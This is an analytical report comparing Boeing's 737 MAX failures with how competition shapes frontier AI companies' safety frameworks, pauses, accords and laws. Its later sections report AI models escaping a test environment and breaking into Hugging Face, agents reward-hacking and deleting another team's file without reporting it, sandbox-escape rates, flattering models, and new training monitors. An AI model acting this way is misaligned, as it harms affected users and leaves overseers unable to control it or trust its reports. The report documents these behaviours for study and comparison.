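In January 2011, the head of Boeing's airliner business, James Albaugh, told employees that the company probably wouldn't put new engines on its own small airliner, the 737, and would instead develop an all-new aircraft for the end of the decade. That spring, American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than ten years, warned that it was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. By July, American had ordered 260 from Airbus and promised to buy 100 re-engined 737s, which Boeing later named the 737 MAX. An analyst estimated that re-engining would cost about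 $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found "tremendous financial pressure on Boeing and the 737 MAX program" to match Airbus's A320neo. According to the committee, this pressure led to "extensive efforts to cut costs", keep to the schedule and avoid slowing production, and in several instances the desire to meet these goals "jeopardized the safety of the flying public". Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. However, much of the evidence comes from Boeing's own documents and managers.

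The documents show most clearly how one commercial goal, avoiding simulator training, affected the design. Simulator time is expensive, and airlines wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without it. The MAX's chief project engineer told the committee's staff that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective". Boeing had also agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required the training. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and could buy 191 more, so the reduction would have totaled at least $391 million if it bought them all.

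The MAX's larger engines and their position on the wing made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor to measure the angle of the oncoming air, so a fault in it could set MCAS off repeatedly.

In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". That year, managers rejected a system for cross-checking airspeed, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training. In March 2016, Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Hours later, the company got the FAA's permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed didn't know that MCAS had been made more powerful.

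In a Boeing simulator test in 2012, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, airlines or pilots about this result, and Boeing said it wasn't required to.

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air flight from Jakarta crashed after a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times, killing 189 people. The FAA estimated in December that the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a fix, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software. On 10 March 2019, the same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people.

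Indonesia's accident report on the Lion Air crash listed nine contributing factors, including the reliance on one sensor and the missing information in the manual, but not competition. This is only weak evidence that competition played no part, because accident investigators mostly establish what failed in the aircraft, the cockpit and the repair shop, and seldom why a company chose one design over another eight years earlier.

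The crashes and the grounding that followed cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. Avoiding simulator training to save the $391 million it might have owed Southwest would have made financial sense only if doing so added less than about two percentage points to the chance of disaster. Boeing also stood to lose sales to Airbus, so the real threshold was higher, but a company that understood the danger would still have had a strong financial reason to fix MCAS. Boeing seems more likely to have misjudged the danger than to have knowingly accepted it. Reputation and liability can't make a company careful about a risk it has convinced itself isn't there, and a deadline makes it easier to dismiss a bad test result.

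### Engineers who check their own employer

The FAA is supposed to keep the riskiest decisions for itself and leave routine ones to authorised representatives, who work for the manufacturer but act for the agency. In 2013, it delegated 28 of 87 approval tasks on the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before approving the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

In a Boeing survey that month, 39% of the representatives who replied had felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, although 90% said they would be comfortable raising it with their managers. At least four representatives knew about the ten-second test, and the committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reviewed its approval of MCAS and found, in a draft report, that Boeing had complied with the rules.

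Approval before sale therefore gave less protection than it appeared to. Drug companies also run their own trials, but government employees judge the results. At Boeing, many of the people who judged whether the aircraft met the rules worked for the same company, and to the same deadline, as its designers. Safety testers at leading AI companies are in a similar position, and in the United States they usually have no regulator's authority to support them when they want to delay a release.

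Delegation can work. American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, over roughly 90 million flights, while the FAA was delegating most of its approval work. The manufacturer's engineers often know the aircraft better than anyone the agency could hire. Delegation is most likely to fail when a new feature is dangerous and the manufacturer has a commercial reason to call it routine, as Boeing did with MCAS.

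### Too much competition or too little

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel so that a supplier could repair rivets, then put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. The removal had not been recorded. Federal investigators blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers, as well as weak FAA enforcement.

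The threat of airlines switching to Airbus is unlikely to have caused this failure. At the end of 2023, Boeing had orders for about 5,600 airliners, nearly eleven years of work at that year's rate of 528 deliveries. Airbus had almost twelve years of work. An airline that switched to Airbus would have had to wait even longer for its planes and retrain its pilots. One reading is that Boeing became careless because its customers couldn't leave.

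Boeing's finances also fit this reading. Between 2013 and 2019, it spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares, more than four times the estimated cost of an all-new small airliner, so thin margins can't explain why it cut 2,000 hours of electronics testing from the MAX programme to save money. Buying McDonnell Douglas in 1997 had left Boeing as the only American maker of large airliners, which made the government reluctant to punish it severely. In 2015, it settled 13 FAA enforcement cases for an initial $12 million, after making more than $80 billion in gross profit over roughly the period in question.

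An older case suggests the same thing. In February 1989, a cargo door tore off a United Airlines Boeing 747 and nine passengers died. According to the FAA's *Boeing 747-122*, investigators criticised Boeing and the FAA for being slow to act after an earlier door incident. The case closely resembles the DC-10's, but the 747 had no rival of its size.

Part of the disagreement arises because "production pressure" can mean pressure to match a rival's product or pressure to deliver aircraft already sold. Boeing faced the first in 2011 and the second in June 2018, when Ed Pierson, a factory supervisor, warned that the rush to build the MAX was harming quality. Airlines pay much of the price on delivery, so a monopolist with a long order book would also have been in a hurry to deliver.

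Aircraft makers compete fiercely for an order for a few months and then face little competition for years. When an airline places a large order, it compares fuel use, price and training costs, and the loser may be shut out for a decade. By the time faults appear, the airline is committed. Too much competition for orders helps to explain the MAX's design, while poor factory work continued partly because there was too little competition afterwards. AI customers can often switch models within days, so weak competition after a sale should be a smaller problem for AI companies. But they face excessive competition for customers more often, because rivals release new models every few weeks.

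Airbus competed for the same orders, and its A320neo has had no disaster like the 737 MAX's, so rivalry alone didn't make such a disaster inevitable. But Airbus had an easier task. The A320 dates from the 1980s and sits high enough to take larger engines, while the 737 is a lower aircraft from the 1960s. Airbus also offered new engines before Boeing did, and it had a different regulator.

Airbus's record under this rivalry also has flaws. In 2020 it agreed to pay €3.6 billion to settle bribery investigations in three countries, so pressure to win sales may have distorted its conduct in ways that crash statistics don't show. In October 2025, a JetBlue A320 suddenly pitched down, injuring passengers. Within a month, Airbus told airlines to fix about 6,000 aircraft before their next normal flights. Airbus acted much faster than Boeing did after the Lion Air crash, but for most of the aircraft,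 the repair only meant going back to earlier software.

### Boeing, its regulator and COMAC in 2026

After the panel blew out, the FAA limited Boeing to 38 MAXs a month. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025, shortly after letting Boeing resume issuing some final safety certificates itself, in alternate weeks. In 2026, Boeing was trying to hold production steady at 47 a month, but slow wing production held it back (Airways Magazine, *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*). Its chief executive was cautious about going to 52 (CAPA, *Boeing testing production rate of 47 aircraft per month*). A new assembly line passed one regulatory hurdle in November, but Boeing must still complete an FAA audit before delivering aircraft from it (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

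The FAA also approved the largest MAX, the 737-10, in 2026. Boeing (2026) says the programme included nearly 1,000 test flights and that the aircraft has an improved system for measuring the angle of the oncoming air. Johnsson and Slutsken (2026) reported on 3 December in *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10* that Canada expected to approve it within weeks. Boeing had once planned to have this model ready in 2020, so its regulators now seem much harder to rush.

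Political pressure can still weaken the rules. A law passed after the crashes would have required the 737-10 to have a modern system for alerting pilots to faults. In 2022, Boeing's chief executive said the company might cancel the aircraft, and that December Congress waived the requirement in exchange for other safety features. Boeing argued that mixing two alerting systems within the 737 family would confuse pilots. Even so, lawmakers take a threat to cancel more seriously when it comes from their country's only maker of large airliners.

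Boeing's customers mostly stayed. In 2025, it won more net orders than Airbus for the first time since 2018.

The main entrant is COMAC, a Chinese state-owned company. Its C919, which competes with the 737 and A320, began carrying passengers in 2023. In 2025, COMAC delivered about 15 C919s, while Boeing and Airbus together delivered more than 1,000 competing aircraft. That year, the head of Europe's aviation regulator said European approval of the C919 would take another three to six years. COMAC is therefore too small to show how entry affects the incumbents' investment in safety. Bombardier, an earlier entrant, helped to set off the race between the A320neo and the 737 MAX, but it couldn't afford to keep competing and handed control of its CSeries jet to Airbus in 2018.

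### Cases chosen because something went wrong

People study the DC-10 and the MAX because they crashed. Suppose that 80 of 100 aircraft programmes face a close rival, that one in ten ends in scandal, and that competition has no effect at all. Eight of the ten scandals will still involve a close rival, and someone who reads only about scandals will conclude that rivalry is dangerous. A fairer comparison includes aircraft that faced the same pressure without a similar failure, and failures without the pressure:

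| Aircraft | Closest rival | Serious lapse | Evidence linking it to competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10 | L-1011 | Cargo door, 1972 and 1974 | Timing only |
| L-1011 | DC-10 | None comparable | None |
| 737 MAX | A320neo | MCAS, 2018 and 2019 | Contract, internal records and testimony |
| A320neo | 737 MAX | None comparable | None |
| 747 | None of its size | Cargo door, 1989 | None |

Two of the four aircraft with a close rival had a serious lapse, as did the 747, the only one without a close rival. Five cases are far too few to estimate an average effect, and the 747 is in the table only because it had a lapse.

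The MAX is still informative because the records link the steps from competition to reduced safety. A rival's order led Boeing to re-engine an old aircraft, a sales contract penalised simulator training, and employees played down MCAS to avoid that training. This is good evidence that competition can reduce safety in this way, but it doesn't show how often this happens, or that Boeing's original plan for an all-new aircraft would have been safer. Regulators grounded Boeing's previous all-new airliner, the 787, in 2013 after battery fires.

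Luck also affects which cases become famous. A BEA slide compares the two DC-10 accidents. In both, air couldn't escape from the cabin quickly enough, but the floor was lightly loaded in 1972 and heavily loaded in 1974. With a fuller cabin, the 1972 flight near Windsor might have been the disaster. Judging companies only by deaths would treat the same faulty door as a minor problem in 1972 and a scandal in 1974. Near misses are a better guide to how careful a company is, if it reports them.

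## What frontier AI companies have written and done under pressure

The leading AI companies publish policies on which dangers they test for and when they would hold a model back. Some also say what they would do if a rival took less care. They can rewrite these policies at any time, so the policies are better evidence of how managers think about competitors than of how much the companies spend on safety.

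### Clauses that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. It requires adequate safeguards before release if a model reaches the High level in any of these areas, and also during development if it reaches Critical, the next level up.

If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards in that area. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

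OpenAI's reason is that someone else's careless release raises the risk everyone faces and limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can prevent. If criminals can already download a model that helps them break into a bank, OpenAI prevents little by refusing to help them. The argument is weaker when several companies use it. Suppose one careless release creates a 10% risk of a catastrophic attack, and each company that then relaxes its safeguards adds half a percentage point. Each company can call its own contribution small, but five such companies add 2.5 points, a quarter of the original risk.

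The clause also gives the least careful developer some influence over OpenAI, because OpenAI only has to stay above that developer's standard. An entrant gains this influence once its model reaches High. The best open-weight models are only months behind, so a leading company can't expect to be the only one with a model at a dangerous level for long.

When OpenAI added the clause in April 2025, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, told Fortune (2025) that the race to the bottom was speeding up. A blog post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" anyway. It also argued that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how to respond to a Critical model, a problem the company faced sixteen months later.

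Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives the company more freedom. When Google decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If those models are equally capable and have few safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. It may also accept its own protection against model theft if other developers protect similar models equally well. Unlike OpenAI's clause, this passage does not commit Google to announcing such a decision or to remaining more careful than the least careful company.

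Google's reason is that some safeguards do society much less good unless all the relevant developers adopt them. This argument is most convincing for model theft, since a thief who can't steal Google's model may be able to steal a similar one from a company with weaker security. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, judged that the April 2026 version of the framework improved on earlier ones, partly by raising the security standard for models that people could misuse. But the analysis criticised the framework for relying on Google's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

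### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, was stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The promise was never absolute, and from October 2024 the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and urged the government to regulate.

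On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company's statement to *Business Insider* also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

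This is unusually direct evidence that competition weakened a safety commitment, because Anthropic itself gives competition as a reason. With the DC-10, one has to infer the motive from timing. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before a rival had forced it to choose between pausing and keeping up. Chilean vehicle inspectors likewise relaxed their standards before their new competitors opened. But the evidence concerns a promise, and doesn't show that Anthropic spent less on safety afterwards.

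The new policy requires Anthropic to disclose more but restricts its choices less. The company must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals. If it justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with rivals, it must explain the comparison. If the comparison is a major part of the justification, the report must be approved by the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect its public mission. Drug makers under competition did roughly the opposite. They kept to the required tests but became less open about the results.

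Three commitments in the policy still depend on competitors. The first two concern models that could automate AI research or dramatically accelerate AI progress:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
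- If all competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained the risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Under the first commitment, the leader no longer has to wait once a challenger catches up. Under the second, Anthropic no longer has to match the others if even one entrant is careless. Under the third, competition can raise safety, much as it did with published crash ratings, though Anthropic doesn't promise to hold back a model to achieve this. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which case applies. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, so it won't necessarily go ahead when a commitment ends.

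In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and relying on arguments that seemed reasonable to the company itself. He still preferred that Anthropic change the rule openly rather than quietly break it later. On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The statement's organisers also cite the February decision. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026).

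Anthropic and its critics agree that companies are racing but disagree about whether a leader that slows down alone does any good. In Gan's model, pausing alone appears to be worth something, but much less than pausing together.

### When a rival gained ground

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests and cost much less to use. A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that it was "invigorating" to have a new competitor and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January and deep research, an agent that compiles reports from the web, on 2 February. It published its safety report on deep research on 25 February, when it made the agent available to more customers.

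Altman's post is good evidence that R1 affected OpenAI's release dates, but not that OpenAI did less safety work. Altman had said before R1 came out that o3-mini was about two weeks away, and OpenAI published that model's safety report on the day of release. The late report on deep research is consistent with a hurried launch, but OpenAI at first offered the agent only to subscribers paying $200 a month and may have seen less need for a public report at that stage.

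On 11 April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for safety evaluations that had once taken months. Testers had six months for GPT-4, while some testers of the new o3 model had less than a week. The newspaper's sources, eight people familiar with the process, linked the change to pressure to release models quickly and stay competitive. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation.

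OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework, published four days later, partly supports both accounts. It says that the company now releases models more often and therefore needs automated tests that can keep up. These may well find more faults per day than people do. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some dangerous abilities had been found only after two months, and a shorter test could miss such abilities. METR, an outside organisation, also said that it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time. This is the best evidence from these episodes that testing time fell, but the *Financial Times* blamed competition in general, so its report can't show how much any one rival contributed.

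Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and it quickly took first place in several public rankings. On 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" in a staff memo reported by The Information and *The Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI postponed work on advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant so that staff could improve ChatGPT. It released GPT-5.2 ten days later. The *Journal* reported that executives had overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the model. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, said that GPT-5.2 had been in development for months and that the code red wasn't the reason for its release that week.

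The products OpenAI is known to have postponed were commercial, so the extra effort didn't visibly take resources from safety work. A less obvious danger came from Altman's request in the memo, reported by the *Journal*, that ChatGPT make better use of signals from users, such as which answers they preferred. In April 2025, OpenAI had withdrawn an update trained partly on users' ratings because it made ChatGPT flatter people and agree with them too readily. If users prefer flattery to accuracy, competing for their approval can make a model worse, just as competing for drivers made vehicle inspectors lenient.

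In autumn 2026, Google was catching up. It released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November, an average of about 16 days apart. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). Google may also have prepared several models at once, so the short gaps between releases don't show that it tested any of them for only 16 days.

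Google's framework requires the company to do a full assessment of a new frontier model's dangerous abilities before first releasing it. Later versions need another assessment only if they are materially more capable and the improvement could undermine the original case for release. Google can therefore release frequent small updates with little extra testing. This is sensible if each update changes little, but it makes judging which changes are material more important when the company is in a hurry.

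OpenAI slowed down in August 2026 even though xAI drew level with it that month, contrary to what critics of competition would expect. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face, looking for material to help them complete the test. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber abilities in an unreleased model called Astra.

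On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused about two weeks of training and was holding back its largest planned run of one type of training. According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also made new monitoring compulsory for training its most capable models. The monitoring is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes and adds about 20% to the computing power needed. OpenAI said it wouldn't charge customers for the extra computing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

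In ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), Altman is quoted as writing that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". Anthropic, which had decided six months earlier that it couldn't promise to act unilaterally, didn't join OpenAI's pause. It said its safeguards already prevented the behaviour that might make a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

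OpenAI had other reasons to slow down besides caution. Its framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The break-in had also embarrassed the company, and Senator Bernie Sanders was threatening action in the Senate (TechSpot (2026), in *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms*). The company's safety record that summer is also disputed. The *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI said the team still existed (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*).

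The pause shows that a written rule can affect a company even when rivals are close. But OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework in the same month that the rule on Critical models first applied. The delay also seems to have done OpenAI little harm. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was indeed Critical (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026), and in mid-November a version of Astra ranked second in the world. A leading company can evidently remain competitive after a short pause, though this one covered only part of OpenAI's work.

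### Attempts to set a common minimum

A shared rule could let companies take more care without falling behind. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, the chip maker Nvidia, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report that the companies promised strong internal controls, an independent auditor to check them, and a board committee to review the results. The accord also covers protections against AI systems gaining access they shouldn't have, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

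Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned a committee of about ten people to oversee it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". As Gan pointed out, the accord doesn't limit speed. Neither Amazon nor any Chinese developer signed it, so some of the challengers pressuring the leaders took on none of its duties.

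If each company chooses its own auditors, those auditors could be too lenient, because they would have the same incentive as credit-rating agencies and vehicle inspectors. OpenAI has tried to limit this problem with the outside assessors it began admitting in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, including METR, and sets rules on conflicts of interest and publication.

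American antitrust law makes it risky for companies to agree on a slower pace. In 1978, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe work. The Court rejected this defence because antitrust law rests on the premise that competition benefits the public, and an industry may not decide otherwise. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed not to train larger models for six months because racing is dangerous, they would be making a similar argument. Agreements to share test methods or warnings about faults carry much less legal risk, since they needn't restrict what any company sells.

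Antitrust law can also protect safety. In 1969, the US Justice Department sued American car makers for agreeing to hold back pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. If companies are allowed to agree on a common level of caution, they may also agree not to exceed it.

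Governments can impose a common minimum without this problem. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. It will also be the first state law to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

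These laws largely require companies to publish their own rules, which the companies can then change. None requires regulators to approve a model before release, as they must for drugs. California's law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Companies also keep their legal duties separate from their more ambitious promises. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers what California and the European Union require, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go further. Anthropic also covers legal requirements in separate documents. The laws therefore protect a basic level of openness, but competition can still weaken any promises that go beyond it.

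Fines are also small relative to the leading companies' revenue. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, about six and a half minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its late 2026 rate of $81 billion a year. The companies may worry more about the publicity.

New York's duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which exempts some of the entrants that could pressure the leaders. A new company can spend hundreds of millions of dollars developing a leading model before it sells much. When Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took first place in a public ranking in March 2024, the company's annual revenue was far below $500 million. New York's law would not require a start-up in that position in 2027 to publish a safety framework, even though it might have less reputation to protect and less money to pay for damage than the companies it was overtaking.

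The exemption probably doesn't attract many entrants, because writing a framework and reporting incidents cost very little compared with training a leading model. Its main effect is to leave the public knowing less about newcomers than about established companies. California partly avoids this by requiring anyone who trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power to report serious incidents and publish basic safety information, whatever their revenue. New York's legislature originally passed a bill that applied to companies spending more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, which would have covered a well-funded entrant before it had many customers. The final law uses the revenue threshold instead.

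## Comparing the safety records of AI leaders and challengers

In the race models, firms that are behind put less of their resources into safety than the leaders do. Outsiders can't see how AI companies divide their resources, but they can test the finished AI models and read what the companies publish. Most of this evidence favours the leaders, although two models from the same company can differ as much as models from rival companies.

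### How often AI agents cheat

An AI agent independently carries out tasks such as repairing a program or freeing up disk space. Some agents cheat by fooling the measure of success instead of doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the testing start-up Gray Swan on 1 December 2026, includes cheating rates for 20 models. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

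| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Several | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

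Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates. Ranking companies by their best result gives roughly the same order as the capability rankings, with Google third and the challengers well behind, as the race models predict. But Google's own models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, a wider gap than that between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7, so one model's score is a poor guide to how careful its developer is. Gemini 3.8 Flash is a lighter model from an earlier generation, and Google may have put less safety work into it or used older training methods.

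Whitehead (2026) reported in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models fared worst. They did badly, but closed models had the two highest rates.

The estimates are rough. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to GPT-6.2 Sol's or to Gemini 4 Neon's. Averages can also hide a problem concentrated in one scenario. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario, and never in the other 24, would score 0.8%. Neither rough estimates nor averaging comes close to explaining Grok 4.7's rate.

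The leading firms rank differently on different tests. In July 2026 UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published cheating rates for five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks. It counted a model as cheating if it broke the rules or went outside the scope of the task, for example by attacking a system that wasn't the target. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that the rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), and that both Anthropic models cheated less than all three OpenAI models. Five months later, on different tasks and with newer models, OpenAI did better than Anthropic. Google's newest models were among the strongest in another of Gray Swan's tests, which measures how well agents resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

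Gray Swan funds its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. But it also sells private tests to AI developers, which gives it a reason to be lenient, though a weaker one than credit-rating agencies have when they are paid by the companies they rate.

### Grades for whole companies

The Future of Life Institute grades companies instead of models. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven experts reviewed public information and companies' survey answers on 37 indicators in six areas. They graded each company from A to F in each area, and the overall grade is the average of the area grades.

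| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 | Current harms, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C− | D− |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D− | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− | C− |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

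The three companies that lead in capability also hold the top three places here. If the nine companies were ranked at random, the chance of this would be one in 84, so the result is probably not due to chance alone.

However, the index mostly measures what companies publish. The current harms area comes closest to measuring what they do, because it covers their models' performance in safety tests, privacy, military use and the handling of incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba are only a third of a grade below Google and OpenAI in that area. Most of their overall gap comes from other areas, such as governance, where Google got a C− and Z.ai an F. Neither Chinese company had published a full safety framework. Meta had a better framework than either of them but a worse grade for current harms. A ranking based on outcomes alone would therefore show a smaller gap between the leaders and some of their Chinese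 challengers.

The institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell a secretive company from a careless one, and that it has to assume official statements are true. Four of the nine companies, including xAI, didn't return its survey. The institute also campaigns on AI policy, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed a statement the institute organised in 2025 against building superintelligence. Another organisation, SaferAI, also rates companies' frameworks, but the institute's index uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence, so agreement between the two would add little support for either.

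Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that, among the challengers, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in half a year while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The change in rank exaggerates Meta's progress, since four challengers had shared a D in December and Meta moved up only to a D+. Since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), Meta's grade for its framework has risen from D+ to C−, but its grade for current harms has fallen from D+ to D−. Part of that fall may come from two indicators, on incidents and military use, that the institute added to the current harms area.

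xAI's decline is harder to explain away. The institute found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team, and a month later xAI drew level with OpenAI in capability. When it released Grok 4.7 in September, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) promised the company's "best-calibrated safeguards to date". Those safeguards may concern harmful requests more than cheating, so Gray Swan's result doesn't prove the statement false. The same announcement gave a price of $6 per million tokens (small pieces of text) of output, against $50 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Buyers could see that difference at once, but they had to wait until December for an independent figure on cheating.

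According to *AI Safety Index* (2026), a two-page summary, the Future of Life Institute publishes its grades partly to create reputational pressure to offset competition that may reward profits over safety. Crash ratings put that kind of pressure on carmakers because buyers care about surviving a crash, but AI customers have little personal interest in a developer's whistleblowing policy.

### Improvement while rivals were close

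The leaders' models have improved in some respects during a period of fierce competition. Anthropic tests its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, which came out in November. Gray Swan's figures also fell, from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5.

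Close rivals didn't stop Anthropic from making its agents better behaved. They may have caused the improvement, but there are at least three other explanations.

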